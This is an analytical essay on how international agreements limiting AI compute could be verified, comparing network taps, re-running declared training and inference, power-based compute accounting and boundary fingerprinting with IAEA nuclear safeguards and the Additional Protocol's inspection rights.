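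Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Koopmanschap and Barten count about five times that many frontier AI chips in the world now.

Researchers also need a reliable way to recognise models and data in a chip's memory when the owner has tried to disguise them, and a better way to prove that a finished chip matches its published design. Chip makers would then have to adopt the more secure designs, even if this made their products slower or delayed their release.

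### Recording the traffic between chips

Inspectors could instead treat the AI chips as untrustworthy and attach their own recording devices, called network taps. Chips working on a large model constantly exchange data, and a tap records a random sample of it. Inspectors would rerun some of the recorded instructions on trusted computers and check that the results match the recorded ones. They would then compare the sample with the traffic the declared program should produce. Traffic that the program could not have produced would suggest an undeclared job or a false description of the declared one.

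Nobody has solved the last step, which is to show that the sampled traffic came from the declared program and nothing else. The sample would consist of low-level instructions and numbers. Inspectors might work out from the program what traffic to expect, or try to reconstruct the program from the traffic. Baker and colleagues sketch both approaches but have no finished method for either.

Taps are also hardest to install where they would reveal the most. The links between individual chips carry terabytes of data a second through proprietary hardware, some of it in the same package as the chip, and manufacturers would have to redesign that hardware to add a tap. The links between servers are slower and more standardised, but a tap there would miss whatever happens inside a server. At 100 gigabytes a second, it would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so inspectors would have to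 sample the traffic. They would also need the keys to any encrypted traffic, and sharing those could weaken the owner's security.

The owner might suspect that the taps are being used to spy, and inspectors might suspect that the owner has altered them. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple published designs that both sides have examined, and taking apart a random sample of the taps.

### Re-running part of the declared work

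In the remaining technical layer, inspectors repeat samples of the declared work to check whether it happened as described, and use sensors such as power meters to check whether the chips did anything else.

During training, developers save checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model. In a method called proof-of-learning, the owner keeps these checkpoints along with the code and the data used between them. Inspectors choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, rerun the training from the first checkpoint on a trusted cluster and compare the result with the second. For inference, they choose requests at random and check that the declared model gives the recorded answers. A difference larger than normal variation would mean the record is wrong or incomplete.

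A match doesn't prove that the owner did the work, because the owner might have constructed a record that passes the test without doing it. Inspectors need further tests to make convincing fakes impractical. The two sides could ensure that training starts from random values and takes its data in a random order. Inspectors could also check whether each checkpoint has memorised the latest data, as a model in training normally does. Limited experiments by Choi and colleagues in 2023 supported these tests, but nobody has shown that the tests would expose every fake. Random ordering also doesn't work for some reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own data during training.

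Accurate records can fail the comparison too. A chip rounds its results as it calculates, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order may depend on the type of chip and the software. If inspectors tolerate such differences, they leave some room for false records. Baker and colleagues listed six causes of variation in inference and proposed a remedy for each, such as converting models to whole-number arithmetic.

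*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (June 2026) suggests that inspectors can manage without that conversion. It reports exact predictions of language models' outputs on four types of Nvidia chip, without special software to make the results repeatable. The inspector has to know certain details of how the owner ran the model. If the owner declares those details, re-running inference becomes more like counting sealed containers than measuring powder, and any difference needs an explanation. Exact re-runs of training are less well established, although Google trained its first Gemini models on equipment that gives the same result every time.

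Inspectors may not have to repeat a whole stretch of training to check it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a company to adapt a model they are not allowed to see. A language model processes data in layers, and AFTUNE records what passes between blocks of layers. The customer receives a hash of each record, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if somebody changed the record. A protected processor can then recompute any one block and compare the result with the record. But rival governments have a much sharper conflict than a customer and a supplier, and they would have the same reasons to doubt the protected processor as any other security feature in a chip.

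All these methods require the owner to keep training data or users' requests. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add only around 0.01 per cent to the cost of inference. Privacy is a bigger problem, because some AI companies let customers choose to have no data kept.

### Compute accounting as a material balance

Inspectors who re-run samples of declared work cannot find a job that is missing from the declaration. To find one, they need something like a nuclear material balance. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe the aim as having the data centre show that too few chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) remain unverified for a violation.

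In the simplest of Baker and colleagues' three versions, inspectors use electricity meters to count the hours in which the chips were active. They then calculate how many of those hours the declared work explains:

explained chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. In an invented example, 10,000 chips are active for 1,000 hours, or 10 million chip-hours in total, and a well-run chip could perform 2 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour. Declared work of 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations would account for 9 million chip-hours and leave 1 million unexplained.

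| Nuclear material balance | Compute accounting |
|---|---|
| Plutonium that passes through the plant (throughput) | Chip-hours in which the chips were active |
| Plutonium that staff measure in shipments and stock | Declared work that inspectors have verified |
| Material unaccounted for (MUF) | Chip-hours that no declared work explains |
| Measurement error | Uncertainty about utilisation, or about energy used per operation |
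| Significant quantity | Compute needed for a forbidden run |
| Alarm threshold | Largest unexplained amount that inspectors will accept |

The main source of measurement error is utilisation, which ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent depending on the work, the hardware and the software. If inspectors assume too low a figure, the declared work will seem to account for chip-hours actually spent on something else. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend assuming a figure close to the best achieved on similar work. But then an honest owner with inefficient software will be unable to account for all its chip-hours. Inspectors could reduce these false alarms by helping the owner improve its software, though that would mean giving technology to a rival.

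A wrong assumption about utilisation is a systematic error, so it builds up from month to month, like the error from a badly calibrated instrument in a reprocessing plant.

In Baker and colleagues' second version, inspectors estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips used. The energy per operation depends on the type of arithmetic, how much data moves to and from memory, the temperature and other conditions, so the same meter reading can fit different amounts of work. In the third version, inspectors check whether power use over time matches what they would expect from the declared work.

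Large data centres, like large reprocessing plants, are harder to account for than small ones. If the uncertainty is a fixed percentage, the amount of compute that inspectors cannot account for grows with the site, while the compute needed for a forbidden run stays the same. Baker and colleagues give no overall uncertainty figure comparable to the 1 per cent that the IAEA expects in reprocessing, so there is no basis yet for setting an alarm threshold. They expect this layer to suit agreements that can tolerate a relatively small share of undeclared computing. Small gaps in different parts of the system could also add up to a large violation, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at, say, half of what the agreement as a whole allows.

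Meters can record chip use continuously, so a data centre would not have to stop work to take inventory, as a plutonium plant does. When Tokai's accounts didn't balance, workers could open the gloveboxes and recover the plutonium. But if a data centre's chip-hours for last month don't add up, inspectors can check only the records, because they can't go back and measure a past computation.

Some of the chip-hours may also have been used for non-AI work, such as physics simulations. Inspectors would need a separate method for re-running each kind of work, unless the owner moved it to other types of chip.

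### What power meters have shown so far

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found in April that no published study had measured how often power-based monitoring gives false alarms when used to detect training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) has since reported some numbers. For 23.4 hours, Kimpson used a sensor outside the chip to record the current flowing into one GPU, the type of chip most AI developers use. Kimpson treated training as forbidden, and inference and idling as allowed.

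Kimpson fitted a statistical model to permitted work alone, so the model needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When Kimpson used the model as a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, after a median delay of 3 seconds.

The monitor also raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. A single alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if each chip at a site of 10,000 raised alarms that often, inspectors would receive more than 1,000 an hour. They would need to combine the readings or dismiss most of the alarms quickly. Kimpson's rule was also simple. Under an agreement that allowed some training, inspectors would have to tell permitted runs from forbidden ones, which may look much more alike. Kimpson adds that incomplete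 or corrupt recordings of the declared work can undermine the method.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines the problem in theory. Even if nobody can tamper with the meter, the operator still controls the workload, the number formats and the chips' clock speed, all of which affect how much computing a given amount of electricity can support. The paper also has to assume that the declared computation really ran, because a power meter cannot confirm this. Sensors are therefore of little use unless someone separately checks that it did, by re-running samples or using some form of cryptographic proof.

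### Fingerprinting what enters and leaves

Inspectors could also monitor the data centre's boundary. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every cable connecting the data centre to the outside world. A device computes hashes of all data passing through and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, while the owner stores the data. Later the inspectors pick some of the hashes, and the owner must produce the matching data in a secure facility. Computers there repeat the computation and check whether the output matches the recorded one. The owner cannot substitute different data, because its hash would not match.

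Under this design, each side would use its own electronics, and passive optical splitters would give both a copy of the light signal in the fibre. The owner could confirm that only correct hashes went to the inspectors, and the inspectors could confirm that the owner had not altered them. The two sides would not have to agree on a processor they both trust, which would be a great advantage because no single technique can reliably show that a chip is free of functions hidden by a capable state.

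If a fraction p of the records is false, then k random challenges will include at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 challenges have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one false record, however much traffic the data centre handles. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay that explains the proposal for general readers, gives a rule of thumb: if n random checks find nothing wrong, inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that less than 3/n of the traffic breaks the rules. With 300 clean checks, that limit would be 1 per cent.

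These are percentages of traffic, and even a small percentage may be a lot of computing at a very large site. The formula, like the IAEA's for plutonium containers, also assumes that inspectors will recognise any false record they pick. Hashes cover only what crosses the boundary, so the owner could still run a forbidden job inside, although it would be of limited use if the results could not get out. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore add checks within the data centre, and they rely on physical monitoring to ensure that the tapped cables are the only way out. They consider the remaining randomness in models' outputs the greatest weakness among the tapped channels, so exact re-running would help here too.

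The proposal fits inference best, because each request leads to a separate answer that inspectors can check. In training, the whole data centre works together for long stretches between checkpoints, and repeating one stretch could tie up the whole site. The essay speculates that this could be easier with newer training methods in which groups of chips work separately for long periods, because inspectors might be able to repeat just one group's share.

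Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, so money is probably not the main obstacle.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also separates collecting evidence from evaluating it. It proposes collecting evidence with network taps and evaluating it by re-running computations in isolated rooms. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing anything else, could replace the re-runs if they mature, but they currently take far too much computing for large training runs. Separating the two steps could also help with the unsolved problems. Baker and colleagues suggest storing programs securely so that inspectors can analyse them once methods have improved, and the prospect of later discovery might deter some cheating.

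### Which tools are ready

Ansari rates the maturity of 20 hardware-related mechanisms on a four-step scale. A mechanism is currently deployable if production systems or functional prototypes exist, and near-term if it needs engineering but no basic research. The two lower ratings cover mechanisms that require research and development and those that are speculative. Ansari based the ratings on a literature review and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed.

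Combining Ansari's ratings with the later experiments gives this picture for late 2026.

| Tool | What inspectors could learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Which customers used how many chips, and for how long | In use |
| Power meters for a whole site | Roughly how much computing took place | In use |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a cooperative owner's chips were training a model | Usable, but untested against deliberate evasion |
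| Signed records of a model's use | Which model answered a request | Commercial services, but not secure enough against a state |
| Exact re-runs of inference | Whether the declared model gave the recorded answer | Demonstrated on four chip types |
| Current sensors on chips | Whether a chip did anything except the permitted work | Experimental |
| Re-runs of training segments | Whether the declared training took place | Limited experiments |
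| Fingerprinting at the boundary | Whether recorded inputs and outputs match the declared work | Design |
| Taps between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared program | Design, with the analysis unsolved |
| Compute accounting for a whole site | Whether the declared work explains all the chip-hours | Design, with the error unknown |

The usable tools work best when the owner is honest. Workload classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them on owners trying to fool them. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature, such as a tamper-resistant counter of operations inside each chip. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need between 18 months and four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to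 come into use.

Ansari suggests that hardware nobody can tamper with may be unattainable, but that inspectors may need only hardware that shows signs of tampering, as the IAEA's seals do. A state that altered its chips would then risk discovery at the next inspection.

Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler measure that does not involve looking at code. Inspectors could limit the data connections into and out of a group of, for example, 128 chips. The chips could still answer users' requests, which takes little data, but could not efficiently join a large training run, which takes much more. This would probably require only minor changes to existing equipment. However, Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, but if such methods improve, the limit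 would have to be tightened and might interfere with permitted work.

Research on these problems has only recently begun. Baker and colleagues surveyed the field in early 2025 and found that most of the problems they listed were getting little or no attention. They warned that the technical layers could probably be circumvented until that changed. Experiments in 2026 made progress, but mostly on inference and on single chips.

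*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, discusses how the US and China could turn broad goals into concrete claims that each could check. It distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treats the three as complementary. Among the tools in the table, re-runs and signed records seem closest to proof-based verification, and taps and meters to infrastructure-based verification. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing, as well as work with public authorities and industry. They also want the two countries to develop the tools in ways that both can trust. This would be especially useful for the trusted cluster, which most of the schemes depend on.

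The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* outlines a workable scheme whose only two main parts are special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and a mutually verified data centre for confidential checks. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and think the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed need years of research. They argue that, in the meantime, more physical access can often make up for missing technology. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend heavily on where its inspectors could go.

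## Where inspectors may go: the Additional Protocol and access to AI facilities

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, routine inspectors may go only to "strategic points", the places in a declared plant where the state and the IAEA have agreed to measure material or install seals and cameras. The model agreement, reprinted in a briefing book by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), also limits how much time inspectors may spend at each facility. A reactor can receive at most 50 inspector-days a year. For a plant that handles plutonium, the limit is generally 30 times the square root of its inventory or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is greater. The plant in Miller's calculation, which handles 7,500 kg a year, could receive about 2,600 inspector-days a year, and a plant four times as large could receive only twice as many.

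Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice at most other plants. They can make some visits without notice. But the routine rules do not provide for visits to buildings the state has not declared.

### Special inspections and North Korea's refusal

Under the same text, the IAEA may seek a special inspection that goes beyond these limits if it considers a state's information and explanations inadequate. This can mean extra visits or access to other places. The IAEA must first consult the state, and it obtains the extra access "in agreement with the State". Disagreements normally go to dispute settlement, but the Board of Governors can demand action at once if it finds that action "essential and urgent".

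Rockwood recounts that the Board used those words about North Korea in February 1993, after Blix reported doubts about the country's plutonium declaration and asked to see additional locations. North Korea still refused, and the agency could not force its way in.

Refusing an inspection can still have consequences. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that the IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council because it cannot verify compliance, without proving that the state diverted material. It has done so after a state refused a special inspection. The right to request an inspection is therefore worth having even if states can refuse, because other governments can see the refusal and respond. But requesting a special inspection amounts to accusing the state, and the IAEA did not request one even over Al Kibar.

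### From Programme 93+2 to the 1997 protocol

Governments had discussed stronger safeguards before they knew about Iraq's secret programme. Mayhew's *Proactive or Reactive* reports that the 1990 NPT review conference drafted recommendations but never formally adopted them. The work sped up after the discoveries in Iraq. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the right to special inspections and asked states to submit the designs of new plants earlier. In December 1993 it set up Programme 93+2, a two-year effort to strengthen safeguards.

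In June 1995 the agency's staff divided their proposals into two parts. Part 1 contained measures that they thought existing agreements allowed, and the agency began to carry these out. The most important, in Rockwood's view, was to evaluate a state's nuclear programme as a whole. The measures in Part 2 needed new legal authority. A committee open to member states, known as Committee 24, worked through a draft protocol between July 1996 and April 1997. The Board approved the Model Additional Protocol on 15 May 1997.

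Mayhew attributes this success partly to constant consultation and partly to the delegates, who argued about technical and legal wording and mostly kept their other disputes out of the negotiations. They also kept the protocol voluntary, which made it easier to approve.

States that accepted more intrusion could get fewer routine inspections in return. Rockwood explains that if the agency is satisfied that a country has no undeclared reprocessing, it can inspect an ordinary power reactor there once a year instead of four times. Many governments wanted such savings. An AI body could offer a similar exchange, with fewer routine visits to companies in countries that gave it wider access.

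### What the protocol's text allows

A state with an Additional Protocol has to tell the IAEA much more than before. It must describe every building on each nuclear site and supply a map. It must list its uranium mines, its larger stocks of raw uranium, the factories that make centrifuge parts and other specified equipment, and government-backed research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it uses no nuclear material. It must report exports of specified equipment every quarter and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. For private research on enrichment or reprocessing, it need only make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information.

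These duties would have covered both Iraq's uranium mining and the neighbouring buildings at Tuwaitha. A government with a secret programme will presumably leave it out of its declaration, but the omission is then itself a violation. Baker adds that finding an undeclared centrifuge workshop would strongly suggest that there was more to find, because a state rarely has a peaceful reason to hide such a facility.

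The protocol also gives inspectors complementary access, the right to visit places outside routine inspection. The activities allowed during a visit depend on the place. The IAEA may not use this access "mechanistically or systematically" to check everything a state has declared. It must give its reasons for a visit in writing. If it has a question about the declaration, it must normally let the state answer before asking for access. Visits take place in working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and the state may send escorts.

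| Place | Minimum notice | What inspectors may do | If the state cannot provide access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a declared nuclear site | 24 hours, or 2 during another inspection there | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals | No exception |
| Declared mines, raw uranium and certain waste | 24 hours | Look around, count and measure material, take samples, examine records | No exception |
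| Declared research and equipment factories elsewhere | 24 hours | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, examine production and shipping records | It must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means |
| Any other place the agency names | 24 hours | Take environmental samples, then look around and measure radiation if the samples do not settle the question | The same, or it may offer a nearby place |

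The agency can cut the two-hour notice further in exceptional circumstances.

Inspectors have the weakest rights at locations in the last row, which would have included Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar before anyone declared them. Early drafts of the protocol would have let inspectors take samples almost anywhere for any purpose. Baker reports that some governments doubted their constitutions would permit this, so the committee narrowed the right. The protocol also covers sampling over wide areas to look for unknown sites, but the agency may not ask to do this until the Board has approved the method.

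Even this limited right has produced results. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board in June 2025 that inspectors had visited three undeclared locations in Iran in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at each. Getting an explanation was harder, and the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025) quotes a resolution in which the Board complained that the issues were still outstanding after numerous exchanges since 2019.

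Chips leave no particles to sample, so AI inspectors would need to look inside immediately, count the chips, read serial numbers and see how much power the equipment was drawing. An AI agreement would therefore have to give inspectors stronger rights at undeclared locations than nuclear inspectors have.

Many of those places would be private property. American law allows complementary access only after the government has given the owner or occupant written notice, which it must send as soon as possible after hearing from the IAEA, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database. One company may own a data centre, another may operate it and dozens more may be tenants, so an AI agreement would need national laws that settled whose consent, if anyone's, inspectors required.

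Under the protocol's managed access rules, a state can ask for special arrangements to protect commercial secrets, physical security or information that would help others build weapons, and it can name the sensitive places in advance. But these arrangements must not prevent inspectors from doing the work needed to rule out undeclared activity. The protocol does not specify how to reconcile the two aims in a particular room, so inspectors and officials have to work that out on each visit.

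### Who can start an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has on paper the strongest right of entry of any global weapons treaty. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, whether or not the site has been declared. The inspected state can use managed access to protect unrelated secrets, but it may not refuse the visit. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council votes against it within 12 hours.

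No government appears ever to have used the challenge inspection provision. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari note in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that challenge inspections go unused when a great power backs the suspected violator. Even when no great power does, the accuser takes a risk, because a government that demands a search and finds nothing has insulted another government and probably revealed some of what its own intelligence services believed.

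| Right | Who starts it | What can block it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA special inspection | The agency, after consulting the state | The state's refusal, though the Board can then demand access | Romania in 1992, refused by North Korea in 1993 |
| Complementary access | The agency | At some places, the state's inability to provide access | In use |
| Chemical challenge inspection | Any member state | A three-quarters vote against it | No known request |
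| Inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Any member state | Fewer than 30 of 51 council members in favour | Treaty not in force |

Of these rights, only complementary access is used regularly. The agency's own staff can request a visit for ordinary reasons, such as an unclear entry in a declaration, and the state loses little by agreeing. Special and challenge inspections both require someone to voice a serious suspicion about a particular government.

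Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose that an AI treaty should include automatic triggers, so that an anomaly in monitored computing would lead to an inspection without any state having to accuse another. This would help with the political problem, but the false-alarm rate would matter much more. A trigger as sensitive as Kimpson's current sensor would send inspectors to every large data centre all the time. Governments would also argue about the trigger's threshold, as they argued in 1963 about whether to allow three inspections or seven, but they would at least do so before anybody was under suspicion.

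### States outside the protocol

At the end of 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, while 47 had only the agreement, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Guinea and Somalia have since brought protocols into force. Bringing a protocol into force can be very slow. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* shows that the Board approved Algeria's text in 2004 and Algeria signed it in 2018, but that it was still not in force at the end of 2024.

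After a state brings a protocol into force, the agency must still evaluate whether it has undeclared nuclear work. In a 2026 statement to the Board, the European Union noted that the agency had reached its broader conclusion for 75 states, meaning that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use, and was still evaluating 63 others with protocols. Baker reports that evaluations were unfinished for 60 of 132 such states in 2021. The unfinished share was about 45 per cent in both years, which suggests that checking whether states have declared everything is slow even where inspectors have the wider rights.

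The United States and China, the countries that matter most for AI, have never accepted the standard Additional Protocol. Like the other three nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT, they have protocols that differ considerably from the model, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2021). The American protocol covers only civilian facilities, excludes activities of direct national security significance and lets the United States decide when to apply managed access. A similar exclusion in an AI agreement would keep inspectors away from military and intelligence computing, which a rival would probably worry about most.

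Another long dispute concerns the state-level concept, the IAEA's practice of evaluating everything it knows about a country and adapting its inspections accordingly. In Baker's example, if the agency believes a state has no reprocessing plant, it can spend less effort on the plutonium in that state's nuclear waste and more on its enrichment plants. The agency had developed 62 of these tailored approaches by the end of 2017.

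Russia challenged the concept in 2012. It and other critics feared that the agency would make political and subjective judgments, and they asked what counted as relevant information and whether the staff could proceed without the Board's approval. Grossi's predecessor, Yukiya Amano, answered with an 11-page report in August 2013, but the Board only took note of it, and Amano had to promise a supplement. Rockwood found it odd that Russia led the challenge, because Russia has no comprehensive agreement and had supported the earlier reforms.

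The critics' worry has some basis. Treating every country alike wastes effort on countries with little to hide, but once inspectors treat countries differently, each country will want to know why. An AI inspectorate with many members would face the same complaint if it visited one country's data centres more often than another's. It could publish its criteria to make its choices easier to defend, but governments could then predict where inspectors would look.

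Exemptions for countries with little to inspect are another gap. Some states with very little nuclear material have a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual checks. In 2005 the IAEA's Board decided that the original version was a weakness and approved a stricter text, but the IAEA reports that 15 states still had the old one at the end of 2024. An AI body might well want to exempt countries with few chips. It would then have to notice soon after a country stopped qualifying, because data centres can grow quickly.

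### The 2026 US-Saudi agreement

Saudi Arabia gave up its small quantities protocol in 2024, so its comprehensive safeguards agreement now applies in full. It has not signed the Additional Protocol, and a planned nuclear cooperation deal with the United States would not require it to. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a Reuters report of 18 November 2026, describes the inspection text the two governments have sent to the IAEA for the Board's approval. American lawmakers have not yet approved the deal itself.

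Saudi Arabia would let inspectors visit any place on a "covered site" with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they were already there, the same notice periods as in the Additional Protocol. But the Saudi text leaves out the right to visit undeclared sites, so inspectors would have no right to go elsewhere to check its statement that enrichment and reprocessing will take place only on covered sites.

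Grossi called the outcome "very satisfactory" for this agreement but acknowledged that the protocol provides more access. He is also running for UN secretary-general and needs the United States to support his candidacy or at least accept it. The best argument for the deal is that Saudi Arabia's programme is young and some short-notice access is better than none. But the crown prince has said that Saudi Arabia will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does, and most of the secret programmes found since 1991 relied on sites that inspectors were not visiting.

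### How much the clean record proves

Baker reviewed the record of nuclear verification for lessons about AI. The study covers treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American-Soviet and American-Russian arms limits, and bans on nuclear tests. In each category, Baker found that the strongest widely used system has had no known major failure. These systems are comprehensive agreements with Additional Protocols, inspections under the INF, START I and New START treaties, and the global network of sensors that monitors for nuclear explosions. Weaker earlier systems did fail, most clearly comprehensive agreements without Additional Protocols, under which inspectors missed programmes in Iraq, Libya, Iran and Syria.

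Baker acknowledges that "no known major failure" means much less if hardly anybody has tried to cheat. Additional Protocols are "nearly untested" against secret weapons work, and Baker knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret plant for making nuclear material while under one. The nearest case is Iran, where inspectors found the uranium particles through complementary access. This single success is weak evidence, because inspectors would quite often succeed once even if their true detection rate were well below half. Other governments had also told the inspectors about at least some of the sites.

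The other two systems have also rarely been tested. Neither Washington nor Moscow is widely thought to have tried to keep far more weapons than the treaties allowed. The one serious allegation of secret cheating came 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, when the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Baker tentatively counts this as a success, mainly for American satellites and sensors. The sensor network has a better record, having detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. A network that caught only 60 per cent of tests would detect all six about one time in 20. But North Korea announced its tests, so they show little about how the network would perform against a government trying to hide one.

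Joining the protocol is also voluntary, and a government that plans a secret programme has a good reason to stay out. Syria never brought a protocol into force under Assad. A lack of detected cheating among members could therefore mean that the protocol deters cheating, that would-be cheats don't join, or that somebody has cheated successfully. Baker offers some reassurance about undetected cheating, noting that governments that build nuclear weapons usually want others to know, for deterrence or prestige, and that changes of leadership have exposed several old programmes.

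That reassurance carries over poorly to AI, because a government or company might gain a great deal from a powerful model without announcing it, and nothing like a nuclear test would reveal that the model existed. The failures of past inspections are therefore better evidence for how to monitor AI than the successes. An AI agreement that limited inspectors to declared sites would probably fail as the early comprehensive agreements did.

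### Access rights for an AI inspectorate

At declared data centres, inspectors would need the right to enter any part of the site, including buildings the owner described as offices or storage. Short notice would help less than it does at nuclear plants, because two hours leaves little time to move tonnes of equipment but plenty to stop or delete a computer program. Visits could confirm that the declared chips were present and that meters and seals were intact, but the record of what the chips had been used for would have to come from monitoring between visits.

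The IAEA already divides its work in this way. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, and it also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend the same order for AI, with continuous monitoring first and visits as a backstop.

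Inspectors would also need access to the supply chain. The equivalent of the Additional Protocol's rules on centrifuge workshops and equipment exports would be declarations from chip factories, packaging plants and server builders, with visits to check that the declarations are accurate. Several of the most important factories are outside both the United States and China, so an agreement between those two alone could not provide this access.

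For undeclared sites, the number of visits allowed would matter as much as the right to make them. The American-Soviet and American-Russian treaties allowed between 10 and 28 inspections a year, according to Baker. Parshall's random searches for small clusters would take at least 267 visits a year, even for the largest training run considered. A government could conceivably carry out that many random searches in its own country, but it would hardly accept them from a rival. Foreign inspectors would have to save their visits for places where satellites, electricity records or informants had already given grounds for suspicion.

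Treaties from the past sixty years give some idea of who the inspectors might be. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. The parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time in treaties between two countries, while an international institution inspected 47.4 per cent of the time in treaties with many members. Institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states did when inspecting each other.

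These figures describe what governments agreed to and don't measure which arrangement catches more cheating. Several mechanisms can also belong to the same treaty, so the sample is smaller than it looks. Still, the pattern makes sense. Mutual inspection is manageable for two governments but not for a hundred, and a finding from an international body is harder to dismiss as an enemy's accusation. The jointly run secretariat in Daley's reference case would be unusual, because it would give two rivals the kind of body that treaties normally create for many countries.

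All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with national satellites and sensors, and all seven that ban concealment from them, come from treaties between two countries. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would like an AI treaty with many members to protect such monitoring too. This would be a small concession for members, since it lets nobody into a building, but poorer members would depend on whatever the countries with satellites chose to share.

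*Trust but Quantify*, a second Uppsala study by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification is. The score combines the number of mechanisms, how deep inspectors may go, whether inspections happen automatically, and three other factors. START I scores highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran scores 48.82. Agreements on more dangerous weapons average about 14 points more than the rest, but there are many exceptions, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had a verification protocol and scores only 18.82.

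Wan and colleagues chose the weights themselves, so small differences in the scores mean little. They attribute the high scores to political symmetry, because Washington and Moscow each had the motive and the ability to demand thorough checks of the other. For AI, they expect governments to accept reporting duties and triggered checks more readily than deep access to models and training data, though two evenly matched AI powers might go further.

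### Whether access that reassures also exposes

Rivals may fail to agree even when they are evenly matched. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the same transparency that shows a state is complying can also reveal weaknesses its adversary could exploit in a later crisis or war. One government needs a minimum amount of access to be confident that the other is keeping the agreement, and the other can allow only so much before it fears for its security. If the minimum is more than the other government can allow, no level of access will satisfy both, even if both would prefer a world with fewer weapons.

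Daley argues that AI makes this harder because both amounts can change. Better analytical software would let inspectors detect more violations from the same records, but also infer more secrets unrelated to the agreement. The inspected side would then want to hand over less. Less complete records would leave more doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement could use to demand more access. Arms control between Washington and Moscow also rested partly on each side accepting that it was vulnerable to the other, and Daley doubts that an AI race would provide a similar basis for restraint.

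Baker, writing three years earlier, is more hopeful and argues that governments managed comparable fears in the nuclear field. Almost every state told the IAEA where its nuclear plants were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons. States have allowed cameras and inspectors near secret centrifuge designs. For 13 years, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it, without entering the factory. Under New START, the host put a soft cover over the warheads on an opened missile so inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

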